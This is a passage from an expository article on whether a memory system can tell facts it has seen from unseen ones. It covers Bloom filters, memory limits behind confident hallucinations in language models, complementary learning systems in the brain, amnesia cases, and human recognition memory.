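Real training is less favourable than these figures suggest. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Adding seven parts of worthless text for every part of useful text cut the capacity for useful facts at 100 appearances by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker, much like a website's name, before all the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A Bloom filter needs only one pass over the data and records a fact equally well whether it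 appears once or a thousand times.

### When most questions are about unseen facts

A "seen" answer can be unreliable even when the false-alarm rate looks low, if most questions are about facts the system has never seen. Suppose a system answers "seen" for 90% of the facts it has seen (hits) and 10% of those it hasn't (false alarms), and 900 of 1,000 questions are about unseen facts. It answers "seen" to 90 of the 100 questions about seen facts and to 90 of the 900 about unseen facts, so "seen" is right only half the time. "Not seen" is right about 99% of the time. Cutting false alarms to 1% while keeping hits at 90% makes "seen" right 91% of the time, but raises the minimum memory from 2.5 to 5.5 bits per fact.

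A system needs more memory per fact if it tests its own guesses. Suppose it tries to find the year the Marl Bridge opened by checking every year from 1800 to 1999 against a tester with a 1% false-alarm rate. The tester accepts the correct year, 1934, along with about two wrong ones. To keep the chance of accepting any wrong year at around 1%, the false-alarm rate for each claim has to be about one in 20,000, which takes 14.3 bits per fact.

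The system could instead store the year itself and look it up. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) uses a standard result that perfect recall of one out of *K* equally likely answers takes log₂ *K* bits. For 200 possible years, that is 7.6 bits, about half as much. But this covers only the answer. The paper's main theorem assumes that the system knows which questions it has stored answers to without using any memory, and the paper notes that recording this would take extra memory.

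*Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (2021) describes data structures that work this way, called *retrieval data structures*. They return the right value for every question they were built with, without storing the questions. For any other question, they return an arbitrary value. A structure built from bridges and their opening years would give the correct year for the Marl Bridge, but it would also give a year for a bridge that was never built. Its output wouldn't show which year was correct, much like the output of a model that answers every question.

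Extra bits can fix this. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, show that a retrieval structure with *r*-bit values can serve as a membership tester with a false-alarm rate of 2^(−*r*). The structure stores a short hash of each question, and the program compares the value it retrieves with the incoming question's hash. For an unseen question, the structure returns an arbitrary value, which matches the hash only by chance. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate adds 6.6 bits to the 7.6 that the bridge table uses for the year, and the total is again 14.3 after rounding. Without the check, a system can still store the answers, but it can't reliably distinguish seen questions from unseen ones.

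### Why some falsehoods get full confidence

Guo and Li prove that when a model with limited memory is scored by *log loss*, the usual rule for training models to give probabilities, its best strategy is quite different from giving facts high scores and the claims it confuses middling ones. Scores of that kind would let a user ignore every claim below some threshold.

Under log loss, the loss for a score of *x* is −ln *x* if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is a non-fact. Confident errors therefore produce large losses. For a fact, a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a score of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a score of 0 gives an infinite loss.

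The best tester gives every fact the same high score, *x*\*. It gives most non-facts a score of 0, and it gives the rest exactly *x*\*. The share of non-facts that get the high score is

*q*\* = 2^(−bits of memory per fact)

Part of the reason is that, in the best tester, every non-fact with a score above 0 shares that score with some facts. If some non-facts scored 0.5 and no fact did, the tester could already recognize them by that score, so it could lower their score to 0 and reduce its loss without storing anything more. The tester can't give up on a few facts by scoring them 0, because its loss would then be infinite. The rest of the proof shows that all the facts should share a single score.

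For example, suppose the tester has 3.3 bits per fact and gives each fact a score of 0.9. One non-fact in ten then also gets 0.9. If "The Marl Bridge opened in 1951" is one of those non-facts, a threshold of 0.8 accepts both that statement and the one with the correct year, 1934. A threshold of 0.95 rejects both, along with everything else the tester has learned.

Here the model accepts falsehoods because it has too little memory to tell them from facts, even though it has seen every fact, its training data contains no errors, and it is free to reject any claim. Kalai and colleagues describe a different cause of hallucination, in which the model has to guess about facts it couldn't learn.

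The exact tie in scores holds only for the best tester under log loss. A less efficient tester may spread its scores out, and a threshold can then remove some false alarms but will also cause some misses. But Guo and Li's formula for hits and false alarms limits any yes-or-no decision, however the system reaches it, so neither a stricter threshold nor a second check that relies on the same memory can beat that limit.

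### Do real networks come close to the limit?

Guo and Li tested the theory on very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained networks with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 weights to accept the 15,145 random strings and reject all others. Each round of training included all the strings to accept and an equal number of new strings to reject.

The networks gave most non-facts scores near 0, but a visible group scored high enough to overlap with the facts, as the theory predicts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the networks' losses, so the networks used only a little more memory than the best possible tester would have needed to do equally well. They stored nearly 2 bits per weight, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

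A network with one weight per string has very little memory per fact. In one comparison, a network stored about 1.8 bits per string, while the theoretical minimum needed to reach its losses was 1.6 bits. With 1.6 bits per string, even the best possible tester gives about a third of all non-facts the same score as the facts.

Guo and Li also varied how heavily training penalized errors on facts relative to errors on non-facts. A heavier penalty on facts made the networks recall them better, but it sharply increased false alarms and reduced the information stored per fact. They therefore suggest training networks more heavily to reject non-facts. Ordinary language-model training instead consists mostly of text to imitate and rarely includes claims to reject.

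A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, already trained on ordinary text. Guo and Li froze these weights and trained a small add-on of about 100,000 or 200,000 weights to recognize 10,000 numbers. The numbers were random 13-digit identifiers in some runs and ISBNs, which identify books, in others. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a valid check digit. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum.

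The model's earlier training sped up learning but gave no visible advantage in the end, even on the ISBNs. The add-on stored far less than its size would suggest, about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per weight. In one ISBN run, it stored 3.4 bits per number. With that much memory, even a perfect tester that never rejected a number it had seen would accept about 9% of the false ones.

Both sets of experiments support the theory for the task it describes, in which networks are trained directly to sort patternless strings. When facts were common instead of rare, making up 30% of all possible claims, the networks used 40–45% more memory than the minimum. An ordinary language model learns facts as a by-product of predicting text, so it probably uses its memory less efficiently than these networks did.

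### Competition from general rules

Some real knowledge follows patterns, which reduce the memory needed to store it. Wang and colleagues trained models on invented facts, some independent of one another and others that followed from a smaller set of basic facts. For the same number of questions, the models handled many more facts of the second kind before their answers broke down. But the rules behind a pattern also take up memory.

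Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide what a model retains from its training data into three parts:

information retained = rules + particular facts + a record of which facts came up in training

If the total memory is fixed, more for one part leaves less for the others. An experiment tested this with small transformers trained on invented family-style relations. For example, if Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first two statements are particular facts, and the third follows from a rule. When the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 to 6,400, networks of the same size produced more false alarms about the particular facts, even though the number of training examples stayed the same. The increase was smaller in larger networks. The experiment shows that the three parts compete, but not how much memory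 each one takes, because it doesn't measure them directly.

The third part of the sum, the record of what came up in training, matters most for a seen-before judgment. A model that has learned the family rule can correctly accept that Carol is Alice's grandmother without ever having read it. But if it reports having seen the statement, that is a false alarm, and it needs the record to avoid this error. Xu and colleagues call this record *excess memorization* and say that a model can discard it to learn and generalize better. They separate it from memory for particular facts, which Vitaly Feldman and others have argued can be necessary for accuracy. So a model could have learned all the facts and rules and still be unable to tell which statements it has read.

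This is a stronger reason for a second store than the shortage of memory is. A separate list of what the system has read could hold the third part without taking room from the other two.

### Larger stores and reworded questions

Guo and Li's theorem also applies to external stores, because their proof is about how much information a memory holds about the facts, whether that memory is a network, a filter or a database. External stores do better because they can be much larger. A database that stores each fact as a 100-character sentence uses about 800 bits per fact, around 40 times the minimum for a false-alarm rate of one in a million. This is why Guo and Li say that memory is no longer the limiting factor once a model can look things up in outside text.

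Changes in wording are a harder problem. A Bloom filter that has recorded "The Marl Bridge opened in 1934" will almost certainly return "not seen" for "The Marl Bridge dates from 1934", because the hash functions send the two sentences to unrelated positions. The guarantee against false negatives covers only exact copies. Even an exact copy of a short phrase may be missed if the filter records text in fixed blocks, as Marone and Van Durme's does, and the phrase falls across two of them. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses a Bloom filter to stop a model from repeating its training text, and the "false sense of privacy" in its title comes from relying on exact matches.

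Networks also handle reworded questions poorly, as Jang and colleagues showed with invented capitals, and storing more facts makes the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues added more invented facts to a model with 32 billion weights, its answers to reworded questions broke down before its answers to direct ones.

One solution is to ask whether an item is close to anything in the collection. *Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives* (Goswami, Pagh and colleagues, 2016) studies this for strings of bits, where "close" means that at most *r* of the *d* bits differ. Checking every nearby string with an ordinary filter takes far too many lookups, about 79 million for a 100-bit string with up to 5 changes. Even at one false alarm per million lookups, a single question would produce about 79 false alarms. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% would take about 33 bits per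 item with an ideal filter, instead of the 6.6 needed for a single lookup.

Purpose-built filters can use much less. Goswami and colleagues prove that the memory per item must grow at least in proportion to

*r*²/*d* + log₂(1/*ε*)

and they describe filters that nearly achieve this. The first term is small when few bits may change, so tolerance for small differences needn't take much memory. It may take a lot of time, however, since finding close matches quickly in a large collection is a hard problem in its own right.

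Similar spelling is also a poor test of whether two sentences state the same fact. Suppose the true sentence is "The Marl Bridge opened in 1934". "The Marl Bridge opened in 1943" swaps only two digits but makes a different claim, while "Traffic first crossed the Marl in 1934" may state the same fact in almost entirely different words. A tester that tolerates enough changes to accept the paraphrase will also accept the false sentence.

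The system could instead convert every statement into a standard form, such as "Marl Bridge; year of opening; 1934", before recording or checking it. An ordinary filter would then be enough, and the memory figures above would apply again. But the converter has to recognize that "the bridge at Marl" is the same bridge and that "opened" and "was finished" may refer to different years. The system will miss a fact it has seen if the converter gives a reworded version a different form, and it will report an unseen fact as seen if the converter gives it the same form as a recorded one. Adding memory to the filter won't prevent either mistake.

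## Why does the brain learn with two memory systems?

The brain seems to have two memory systems so that it can learn new things quickly without losing what it already knows. If a network learns quickly, by making large changes to connections that already hold other knowledge, it can ruin much of that knowledge. According to *complementary learning systems theory*, mammals avoid this by pairing a fast learner of specifics, the hippocampus (a small structure deep in each side of the brain), with a slow learner of general structure, the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer). The two-store proposal for AI draws on this theory, though saving room in the network is another reason for a second store.

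### What hippocampal damage destroys and spares

In 1957, William Scoville and Brenda Milner described HM, a patient who had undergone an operation that removed large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain. HM could remember very little of what happened after the operation, or in the weeks and months before it, but his intelligence and memories of earlier years seemed intact.

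In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) built their theory on cases of hippocampal damage. People with this damage find it very hard to learn arbitrary pairs of words, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", but with practice they can learn to trace a figure in a mirror or read mirror-reversed print. After studying items that share a pattern, they judge as well as anyone else whether a new item fits it. They can still learn what many experiences have in common, but they have mostly lost the ability to learn a new, arbitrary combination from one or a few exposures.

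Whether a memory survives also depends on its age. In some severe cases, people lose memories from the previous 15 years or more but keep older ones. In two experiments, rats that had surgery within a day of an experience showed no sign of remembering it, while rats that had the same surgery later did much better. This suggests that the neocortex was gradually acquiring the memory with help from the hippocampus, a process called *consolidation*. If the neocortex had stored a full copy at the start, waiting could only have weakened it.

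McClelland and colleagues asked why the brain would take years to transfer a memory to the neocortex when the neocortex could, in principle, store it straight away.

### How new learning destroys old knowledge

They looked for the answer in small artificial networks that learn, as language models do, by adjusting weights to reduce errors. One network, designed by David Rumelhart, received the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and had to produce the right completions, here "grow", "move" and "fly". Training went through all the facts repeatedly, changing the weights slightly each time.

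After 25 rounds of training, the network's internal codes for two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish had no sensible arrangement. For example, the code for "oak" was closer to the code for "canary" than to the code for "pine". After 200 rounds, the codes separated plants from animals. After 500, they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. When further training added only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, the network gave "sparrow" a code similar to those for "robin" and "canary". It then correctly answered other questions about sparrows when the answer was the same for robins and canaries.

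McClelland and colleagues next taught the trained network about penguins, which are birds that swim and can't fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, over and over, the network learned them quickly. But it began to treat all the other animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as things that swim and can't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, which they call *interleaved learning*, the network took much longer to learn about penguins but kept almost everything it had already learned.

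The damage in the first case is an example of *catastrophic interference*, in which learning something new destroys older knowledge. The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen had demonstrated a more severe case in 1989. Their network learned a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive–banana". People can still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

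A network can prevent interference between items by giving each one its own units. But it can apply what it knows about robins to sparrows only if the two share units, so separating items also removes much of its ability to generalize.

Slow learning has a further advantage, which McClelland and colleagues explain with a simple rule for changing the weight *w* between two units:

Δ*w* = *ε*(*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ − *w*)

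Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activities of the two units during one experience, and *ε* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one unit stands for "bird" and the other for "flies", and nine out of ten birds can fly. If *ε* is 1, the weight jumps to 0 after each flightless bird and back to 1 after the next robin. If *ε* is 0.01, the weight settles near 0.9, and one penguin lowers it only to 0.891. A small learning rate therefore gives a better estimate of what is usually true. In networks with several layers, weight changes also have to be small because the best value for each weight depends on all the others.

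### Separate codes and replay

An animal that could only learn slowly would be in danger. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), which updates the theory, gives the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. The animal needs to learn to avoid that place from this one encounter, rather than by gradually adjusting its connection weights over several more.

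In the theory, the hippocampus can learn this quickly because it gives each experience a distinct code, even when two experiences are much alike. This is called *pattern separation*. It depends partly on sparse activity, meaning that only a small share of the neurons fire at once. O'Reilly and Norman point out in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that firing is much sparser in the hippocampus than in the neocortex, and that sparser activity reduces overlap. If each experience activates a random quarter of 10,000 neurons, any two experiences share about 625 active neurons. If each activates only 1%, or 100 neurons, they share about one. Large changes to the connections of one experience's neurons then hardly affect the other's.

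The hippocampus also has to recover a whole memory from part of it, which is called *pattern completion*. When it stores an experience, it strengthens the connections among the neurons that were active, so that later activity in some of them tends to reactivate the whole group. Seeing the watering hole can then bring back the memory of the lion.

The stored experience can also reach the neocortex without a cue from the surroundings, a process called *replay*. McClelland and colleagues cite recordings from 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons in rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored a new place tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept elsewhere, but they had not done so when it slept before exploring. Kumaran and colleagues add that replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, which allows many repetitions in one sleep. They also report that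 rats consolidate memories less well when experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity that carry replay.

This suggests an answer to both of the 1995 questions. The hippocampus stores new experiences where they can't overwrite older knowledge. It then replays them gradually, mixed with other experiences, which gives the neocortex the kind of training that worked in the penguin example. Consolidation is slow because faster changes to the neocortex would interfere with what it already knows.

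Replay can favor some experiences over others. There is evidence that rats replay routes through rewarded places more than other routes, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus gives extra weight to rare but important events. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one aggressive dog could then learn from the aggressive one despite the many friendly ones. But a memory that is replayed too often may come to dominate, as may happen in post-traumatic stress disorder.

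### Learning facts without remembering events

Children with early damage to the hippocampus can still learn facts, even when they have severe trouble remembering events. In *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues (1997) described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides, from brain injuries that occurred at birth, by age 4, and at age 9. All three were severely forgetful about everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. If all facts had to pass through the hippocampus, they should have had trouble learning facts too. The researchers concluded that only episodic memory depends fully on the hippocampus.

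This condition is now called *developmental amnesia*. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reviews later research, including a group of 18 patients with an average IQ of 95. The patients' average score on a memory scale, where 100 is normal, was 61.

One patient, Jon, often visits the researchers' laboratory in London and takes the lift up from a nearby underground station. On one visit the lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he had no memory of the climb and said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had used his general knowledge to answer a question about that particular day, and his answer was confident and plausible but false.

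Jon knows about as many facts as university students do, but he learns new ones slowly. In one study, students needed three attempts to recall a set of unfamiliar facts reliably, while Jon recalled only half after six. Twelve weeks later the difference had nearly disappeared, mostly because the students had forgotten so much. Jon recalled 17% of the facts from the first session, and the students recalled 20%.

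The theory predicts that someone who relies mainly on the neocortex will learn slowly, through repetition. Some evidence fits this prediction less well. Valentine, another patient, remembered recent facts about her own life, such as the names of teachers, better than other people of her age, and seemed to have learned them readily. Damage in adulthood also has different effects. PS, a patient injured at 40, kept the vocabulary she already had but was poor at learning words that entered the language afterwards. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganize itself to learn facts despite the damage.

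These patients also don't show what a person could learn without a hippocampus. In the group of 18, the hippocampus was 28–62% smaller than normal, and Jon has genuine memories of a few events. The evidence better supports two partly separate systems than two independent ones.

### What should the slow system absorb?

The original theory suggests that the neocortex can eventually take over any memory that the hippocampus replays often enough. But some detailed personal memories seem to need the hippocampus however old they are. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) propose that the brain might leave them there because moving everything into the neocortex can make the neocortex worse at dealing with new situations.

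Their model has a "teacher" that stands for the environment, a "student" for the neocortex and a "notebook" for the hippocampus. The teacher produces examples by the rule

*y* = **w** · **x** + noise

where **x** is a list of 100 input numbers, **w** is a fixed list of weights that the student has to discover, and *y* is the output. The notebook stores 100 examples as soon as they appear. It then replays them at random, and the student adjusts its own weights to reproduce the outputs. Sun and colleagues tracked the student's errors on the stored examples and on new ones from the same teacher.

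Without noise, more replay reduced the student's errors on both stored and new examples. When the rule explained 80% of the variation in the outputs and noise explained the rest, errors on the stored examples kept falling, but errors on new examples fell and then rose because the student had started to learn the noise as if it were part of the rule. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. When the rule explained only about 5% of the variation, any transfer at all could do harm. The danger was greatest when the number of stored examples equalled the number of weights in the student.

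Sun and colleagues therefore propose that consolidation stops when more of it would hurt generalization. The student then handles new cases, and the notebook still recalls the old examples exactly. They illustrate this with a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. She should consolidate what she learns about how birds fly and how strawberries taste. Her father's shirt happened to match the strawberries, and only the hippocampus should keep that coincidence.

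The two-store proposal for AI divides memory differently, separating particular facts from general patterns. Sun and colleagues count "Paris is the capital of France" as fully predictable, because it will still be true the next time it comes up. By the same reasoning, the year the Marl Bridge opened belongs in the slow system, even though it is a single arbitrary fact, while the memory of reading it on a plaque one afternoon belongs in the notebook. A brain that worked like this would keep many facts in one system and the evidence of having encountered them in the other.

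It is uncertain whether brains work like this. The brain would have to estimate how predictable an experience is, and Sun and colleagues doubt that it uses the methods in their model, such as setting some memories aside to test the student. The theory can reproduce many patterns of amnesia, but only by assuming that some experiments involved more predictable experiences than others, and nobody yet knows how to measure that predictability. The theory is better supported as a warning to people who design learning systems, since modern neural networks also overfit.

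### Where the division blurs

The original theory attributed generalization to the neocortex, but the hippocampus seems to take part in it too. In some experiments, people study pairs of objects, such as A with B and B with C, and then have to work out that A and C are related, although they never saw them together. The hippocampus helps them do this. Some researchers think it stores overlapping pairs as one combined memory. Kumaran and colleagues describe a model in which the pairs stay separate. Seeing A activates the memory of A with B, B then activates the memory of B with C, and the link from A to C appears only during recall. It isn't yet clear which account is right, and both could be true in different circumstances.

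Whether memory keeps related statements separate or merges them affects whether a person can tell what they have seen before. Suppose someone reads that the Marl Bridge opened in the same year as the town's market hall, and elsewhere that the hall opened in 1934. If memory keeps the two statements separate, the person can work out the bridge's date and could still notice that no source gave it. If memory merges them, the date may seem like something the person read. Kumaran and colleagues think that even when memories are stored separately, replaying them together may produce new combinations that the hippocampus then stores. A fast store that works this way would contain things that never happened, at least in the form stored.

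The neocortex can learn faster than the original theory allowed. In one experiment, rats took several weeks to learn which of six flavours of food went with which place in an arena. They then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats in an unfamiliar arena did not learn this quickly. A simulation with the same kind of network as in 1995 explains why. The network quickly learned about a new bird that flies, which fitted what it knew, but it needed slow, mixed training to learn about a bird that swims and can't fly. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to say that how fast the neocortex learns depends on what it already knows.

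A neocortex-like network can also remember individual items, within limits. Fontaine and Alexandre (2025), in *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, used a network in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and learning reduces the errors in those predictions. They trained it on images of handwritten 4s and 7s, then showed it the top halves of some training images and had it fill in the rest. After training on only 64 images, it could reconstruct those images but handled new ones less well. After training on about 10,000, it recalled particular images less well, and its reconstructions mostly reflected what 4s and 7s look like in general.

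Fontaine and Alexandre take this as a reason for having a hippocampus. But their network had only about 27,500 weights, so the result doesn't show how many individual items a larger network could hold. Language models are slow learners that are similar in some ways, and Calderon and colleagues found that the largest had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in the test.

*GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026) models the two systems working together. The cortical part compresses an image of a coloured digit into a short list of numbers, from which it can rebuild the image. The hippocampal part compresses that list again to make a *key*, which can also include the time of the encounter, and stores the key with the cortical version of the item. To recall an item, the model compares a new key with all the stored ones and retrieves the closest matches.

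The cortical part generalizes well. In each of 50 experiments, D'Alessandro and colleagues left out one combination, such as all the red 5s, and the model could still produce recognizable images of it by combining "red" with "5". The model can also judge whether it has seen an item by checking how closely the item matches a stored key. In tests with lists of 5 to 200 items, it found the right key less often when the list was longer or the hippocampal part compressed the items more. That score covers only stored items, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly recognizes new items that closely resemble old ones.

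In *GENESIS*, an episode is only as accurate as the cortical code it comes from. If the cortical part has too little capacity, it gives different examples of the same digit nearly the same code, and the episodic store can't restore the differences. So adding a second store to an AI system won't help it distinguish two facts if the part that writes to the store gives both the same code.

### A solution to interference

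Complementary learning systems theory explains how an animal can learn quickly from one event without damaging what it already knows. The 1995 paper was meant to explain why the hippocampus is necessary and why consolidation is slow, not how the animal knows what it has learned. Later researchers have used the theory to model recognition and its errors.

Engineers can often avoid interference more simply by mixing old and new examples, since, as Kumaran and colleagues note, developers of neural networks usually have the whole training set available. Interference becomes a serious problem when a system has to keep learning from new experiences as they arrive. *Episodic looking* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) applies the theory to that case, with a fast memory that adjusts how a slower image-recognition network interprets each picture. The combined system forgot less than the slower network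 did alone, though its overall accuracy was slightly below that of other methods for continual learning. The tests measured how well it classifies images, and a system could pass them without being able to identify which images it had seen before.

Consolidation can even remove the information needed to judge whether something has been seen before. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watches Neil Armstrong step onto the Moon on live television during a family party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If the person later recalls Armstrong's words in many settings, but not the party, the neocortex will keep the words but no reliable memory of where they came from. Under the theory, this is a success, because the useful fact has joined the person's general knowledge without disturbing the rest. If the hippocampus erased each experience once the neocortex had absorbed it, it would still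 prevent interference, but it would leave no record of when or where the person had encountered the fact.

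## Do people, who have two memory systems, know what they have seen?

People are very good at recognizing pictures they saw hours or days ago, and they often notice quickly when they don't know the answer to a question. They do worse when something new closely resembles what they have seen, or when they have to say where a memory came from. Some of their success may not depend on the hippocampus, so human memory only partly supports the idea that judging whether something has been seen before requires a separate memory store.

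### Recognizing thousands of pictures

Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for about five seconds each. Right after the last session, the students took a test of 160 trials, each pairing a photograph from the set with a new one, and chose the one that looked more familiar. They were correct 83% of the time. Since someone who remembered nothing would get half right, Standing corrected for lucky guesses and estimated that the students had retained about 6,600 photographs.

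Other groups studied fewer photographs, or single words from a dictionary:

| Items shown | Photographs retained (estimate) | Words retained (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 400 | 286 | 234 |
| 1,000 | 770 | 615 |
| 4,000 | 2,490 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 6,600 | not tested |

The number retained kept rising with the number shown, and Standing found no upper limit. Students retained fewer words than photographs at every set size, but the comparison is slightly unfair. They had all met words like "salad" and "cotton" many times, so to recognize a word they had to know that it was in that particular list. They had never seen the new photographs anywhere, so they only had to judge whether they had seen a photograph before, which is closer to asking an AI system whether it has ever met a fact.

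These scores aren't hit rates and can't reveal false alarms, because people choosing between two pictures never have to decide whether a single picture is familiar enough to count as seen. *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) used both this kind of test and one with single pictures. Fourteen adults looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours, and pressed a key whenever a picture repeated. They caught 96% of the repeats and pressed the key for only 1.3% of the new pictures, which gives an excellent *d′* of about 4. Although only about one picture in eight was a repeat, about 92% of key presses were correct. People still caught about 80% of the repeats when more than 1,000 other pictures had come in between.

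Afterwards, the same people saw 300 pairs of pictures, each with one old and one new picture, and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. So they remembered more than the kind of object they had seen.

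To estimate how much memory this takes, Brady and colleagues use a model that gives each picture a random code and makes a mistake when a new picture has the same code as an old one. By this estimate, recognizing the different kinds of object takes 13.8 bits per picture, and the finer distinctions raise the total to 17.8. But random codes are an inefficient way to check whether a picture was seen before. By the formula for ideal testers, a tester that accepted every old picture and 16% of new ones would need only 2.6 bits per picture, and it would score 92% on the easiest pairs. A high score on dissimilar pictures is therefore weak evidence that someone has a detailed record of each one.

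The score also depends on how much the pictures differ. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* (2022) describes an experiment in which people studied 400 pictures of doors and recognized about 85% of them. When the researchers removed the details surrounding the doors, accuracy fell by 20%. The opening years of 400 small bridges would probably be more like the bare doors than like Brady and colleagues' 2,500 different objects.

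### A familiar face and a remembered name

Psychologists distinguish *recollection*, remembering the details of an earlier encounter, from *familiarity*, the sense of having met something before. Someone at the supermarket may look familiar for a while before one remembers that she is the vet.

*Modeling Hippocampal and Neocortical Contributions to Recognition Memory* (Norman and O'Reilly, 2003) presents a computer model that extends the theory of two learning systems. In the model, the hippocampus supplies recollection and the cortex around it supplies familiarity.

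The cortical part has 1,920 units. A new item activates many of them weakly. Learning strengthens the connections to the units that responded best, and these units then suppress the others. So the next time the item appears, a smaller group responds more strongly. Familiarity in the model is the average activity of the 192 most active units. LibreTexts' *Familiarity and Recognition Memory* describes the result as a single graded value that indicates only coarsely whether someone has met an item recently.

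The hippocampal part gives each item a more distinct code and tries to recall the whole item from whatever it receives. Each item has 24 features, and the model scores the recall as

(features that match − features that do not match) / 24

For example, if an item brings back 20 matching features and 4 that don't match, the score is 16/24, or about 0.67. The model can also use the mismatches themselves to reject a new word. If it has studied "rats" and then receives "rat", it may recall "rats", detect the difference and reject "rat". Norman and O'Reilly call this *recall-to-reject*.

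The same strategy would help someone who has read that the Marl Bridge opened in 1934 and later sees a claim that it opened in 1943. Almost everything in the claim is familiar, so a person relying on familiarity would tend to accept it. But if the claim reminds them of the original sentence, they can see that the years differ.

In the model, familiarity scores for old and new items overlap heavily, so any threshold counts some new items as old or some old items as new. Recall, when it happens, is usually more reliable than familiarity, because most new items trigger no recall. However, old items sometimes fail to trigger it too.

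This predicts an unusual pattern in people who have lost the hippocampus but kept the cortex around it. They should do badly when asked, yes or no, whether they have seen a new item that closely resembles an old one. But they should do fairly well when they see an old item next to its near-copy and have to choose between them, because both will be similarly familiar and even a small difference between them is reliable. Norman and O'Reilly report that other researchers found this pattern in a patient known as YR, whose damage was largely limited to the hippocampus. One patient isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that a system with only familiarity might correctly prefer 1934 to 1943 when shown both, yet still accept 1943 when shown that year alone.

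### One process or two?

Many psychologists doubt that recognition normally involves two processes. In most mathematical models of recognition, a person compares the test item with everything in memory at once and gets a single number for how well it matches. These models explain a wide range of results, including some that at first seemed to require recall.

Behavioral tests alone can't easily settle the dispute. The usual methods for measuring recollection and familiarity separately depend on the assumption that the two vary independently. Researchers can't check that assumption without measuring familiarity on its own, which requires the same assumption. Brady and colleagues couldn't tell how much their participants relied on each, though many participants said they remembered the details that identified the correct answer.

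Evidence from brain damage is mixed too. Damage to the hippocampus severely impairs recall. Some studies found that it impairs recognition about as much, while others found recognition relatively intact. Damage that also includes the surrounding cortex always impairs recognition.

One reason for the disagreement, according to Norman and O'Reilly's model, is that partial damage to the hippocampus can impair recognition more than complete damage. A partly damaged hippocampus no longer gives items distinct codes, so it starts to recall things in response to new items as well as old ones. This misleading recall obscures the useful information from familiarity. Consistent with this, an analysis of many lesion studies found that larger hippocampal lesions went with milder recognition problems. For AI, this suggests that a system with an unreliable store of specific items could be worse at judging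 what it has seen than one with no such store.

Both accounts allow familiarity to support much of recognition. In Norman and O'Reilly's model, familiarity comes from the same cortical network that learns general features, although other researchers argue that separate groups of neurons handle familiarity and feature learning. A system may therefore be able to produce a useful "seen" signal without a separate episodic store. The features for known names that Ferrando and colleagues found in language models may be a crude example. But familiarity alone can't identify where an item came from, and it is least useful for distinguishing close alternatives such as 1934 and 1943.

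### Knowing that one doesn't know

In a recognition test, people see the item they have to judge. When someone asks what year the Marl Bridge opened, there is no item to recognize, but most people would still say "I don't know" almost at once.

Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey studied how people decide that they don't know something in 1981. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended the work to stories. They found that people can be quicker to say "don't know" about something a story never mentioned than about something it explicitly described as unknown. A likely explanation is that people first search memory for anything relevant. If they find nothing, they can stop, but if they find something, they have to work out whether it answers the question. Someone who had read that nobody recorded the year a bridge opened would then take longer to say "I don't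 know" than someone who had never heard of the bridge.

Stopping early also saves effort. Ackerman (2026) points out in *It's Time to Opt Out* that people working through a set of problems or questions tend to spend the most time on the hardest ones, where they are least likely to succeed. Giving up quickly on some of these leaves more time for the rest.

However, having no memory of an event isn't always good evidence that it didn't happen. Someone who can't remember shaking hands with a president can safely conclude that they never did, because people rarely forget such a thing. But the same person may have shaken hands with a plumber several times and not remember it.

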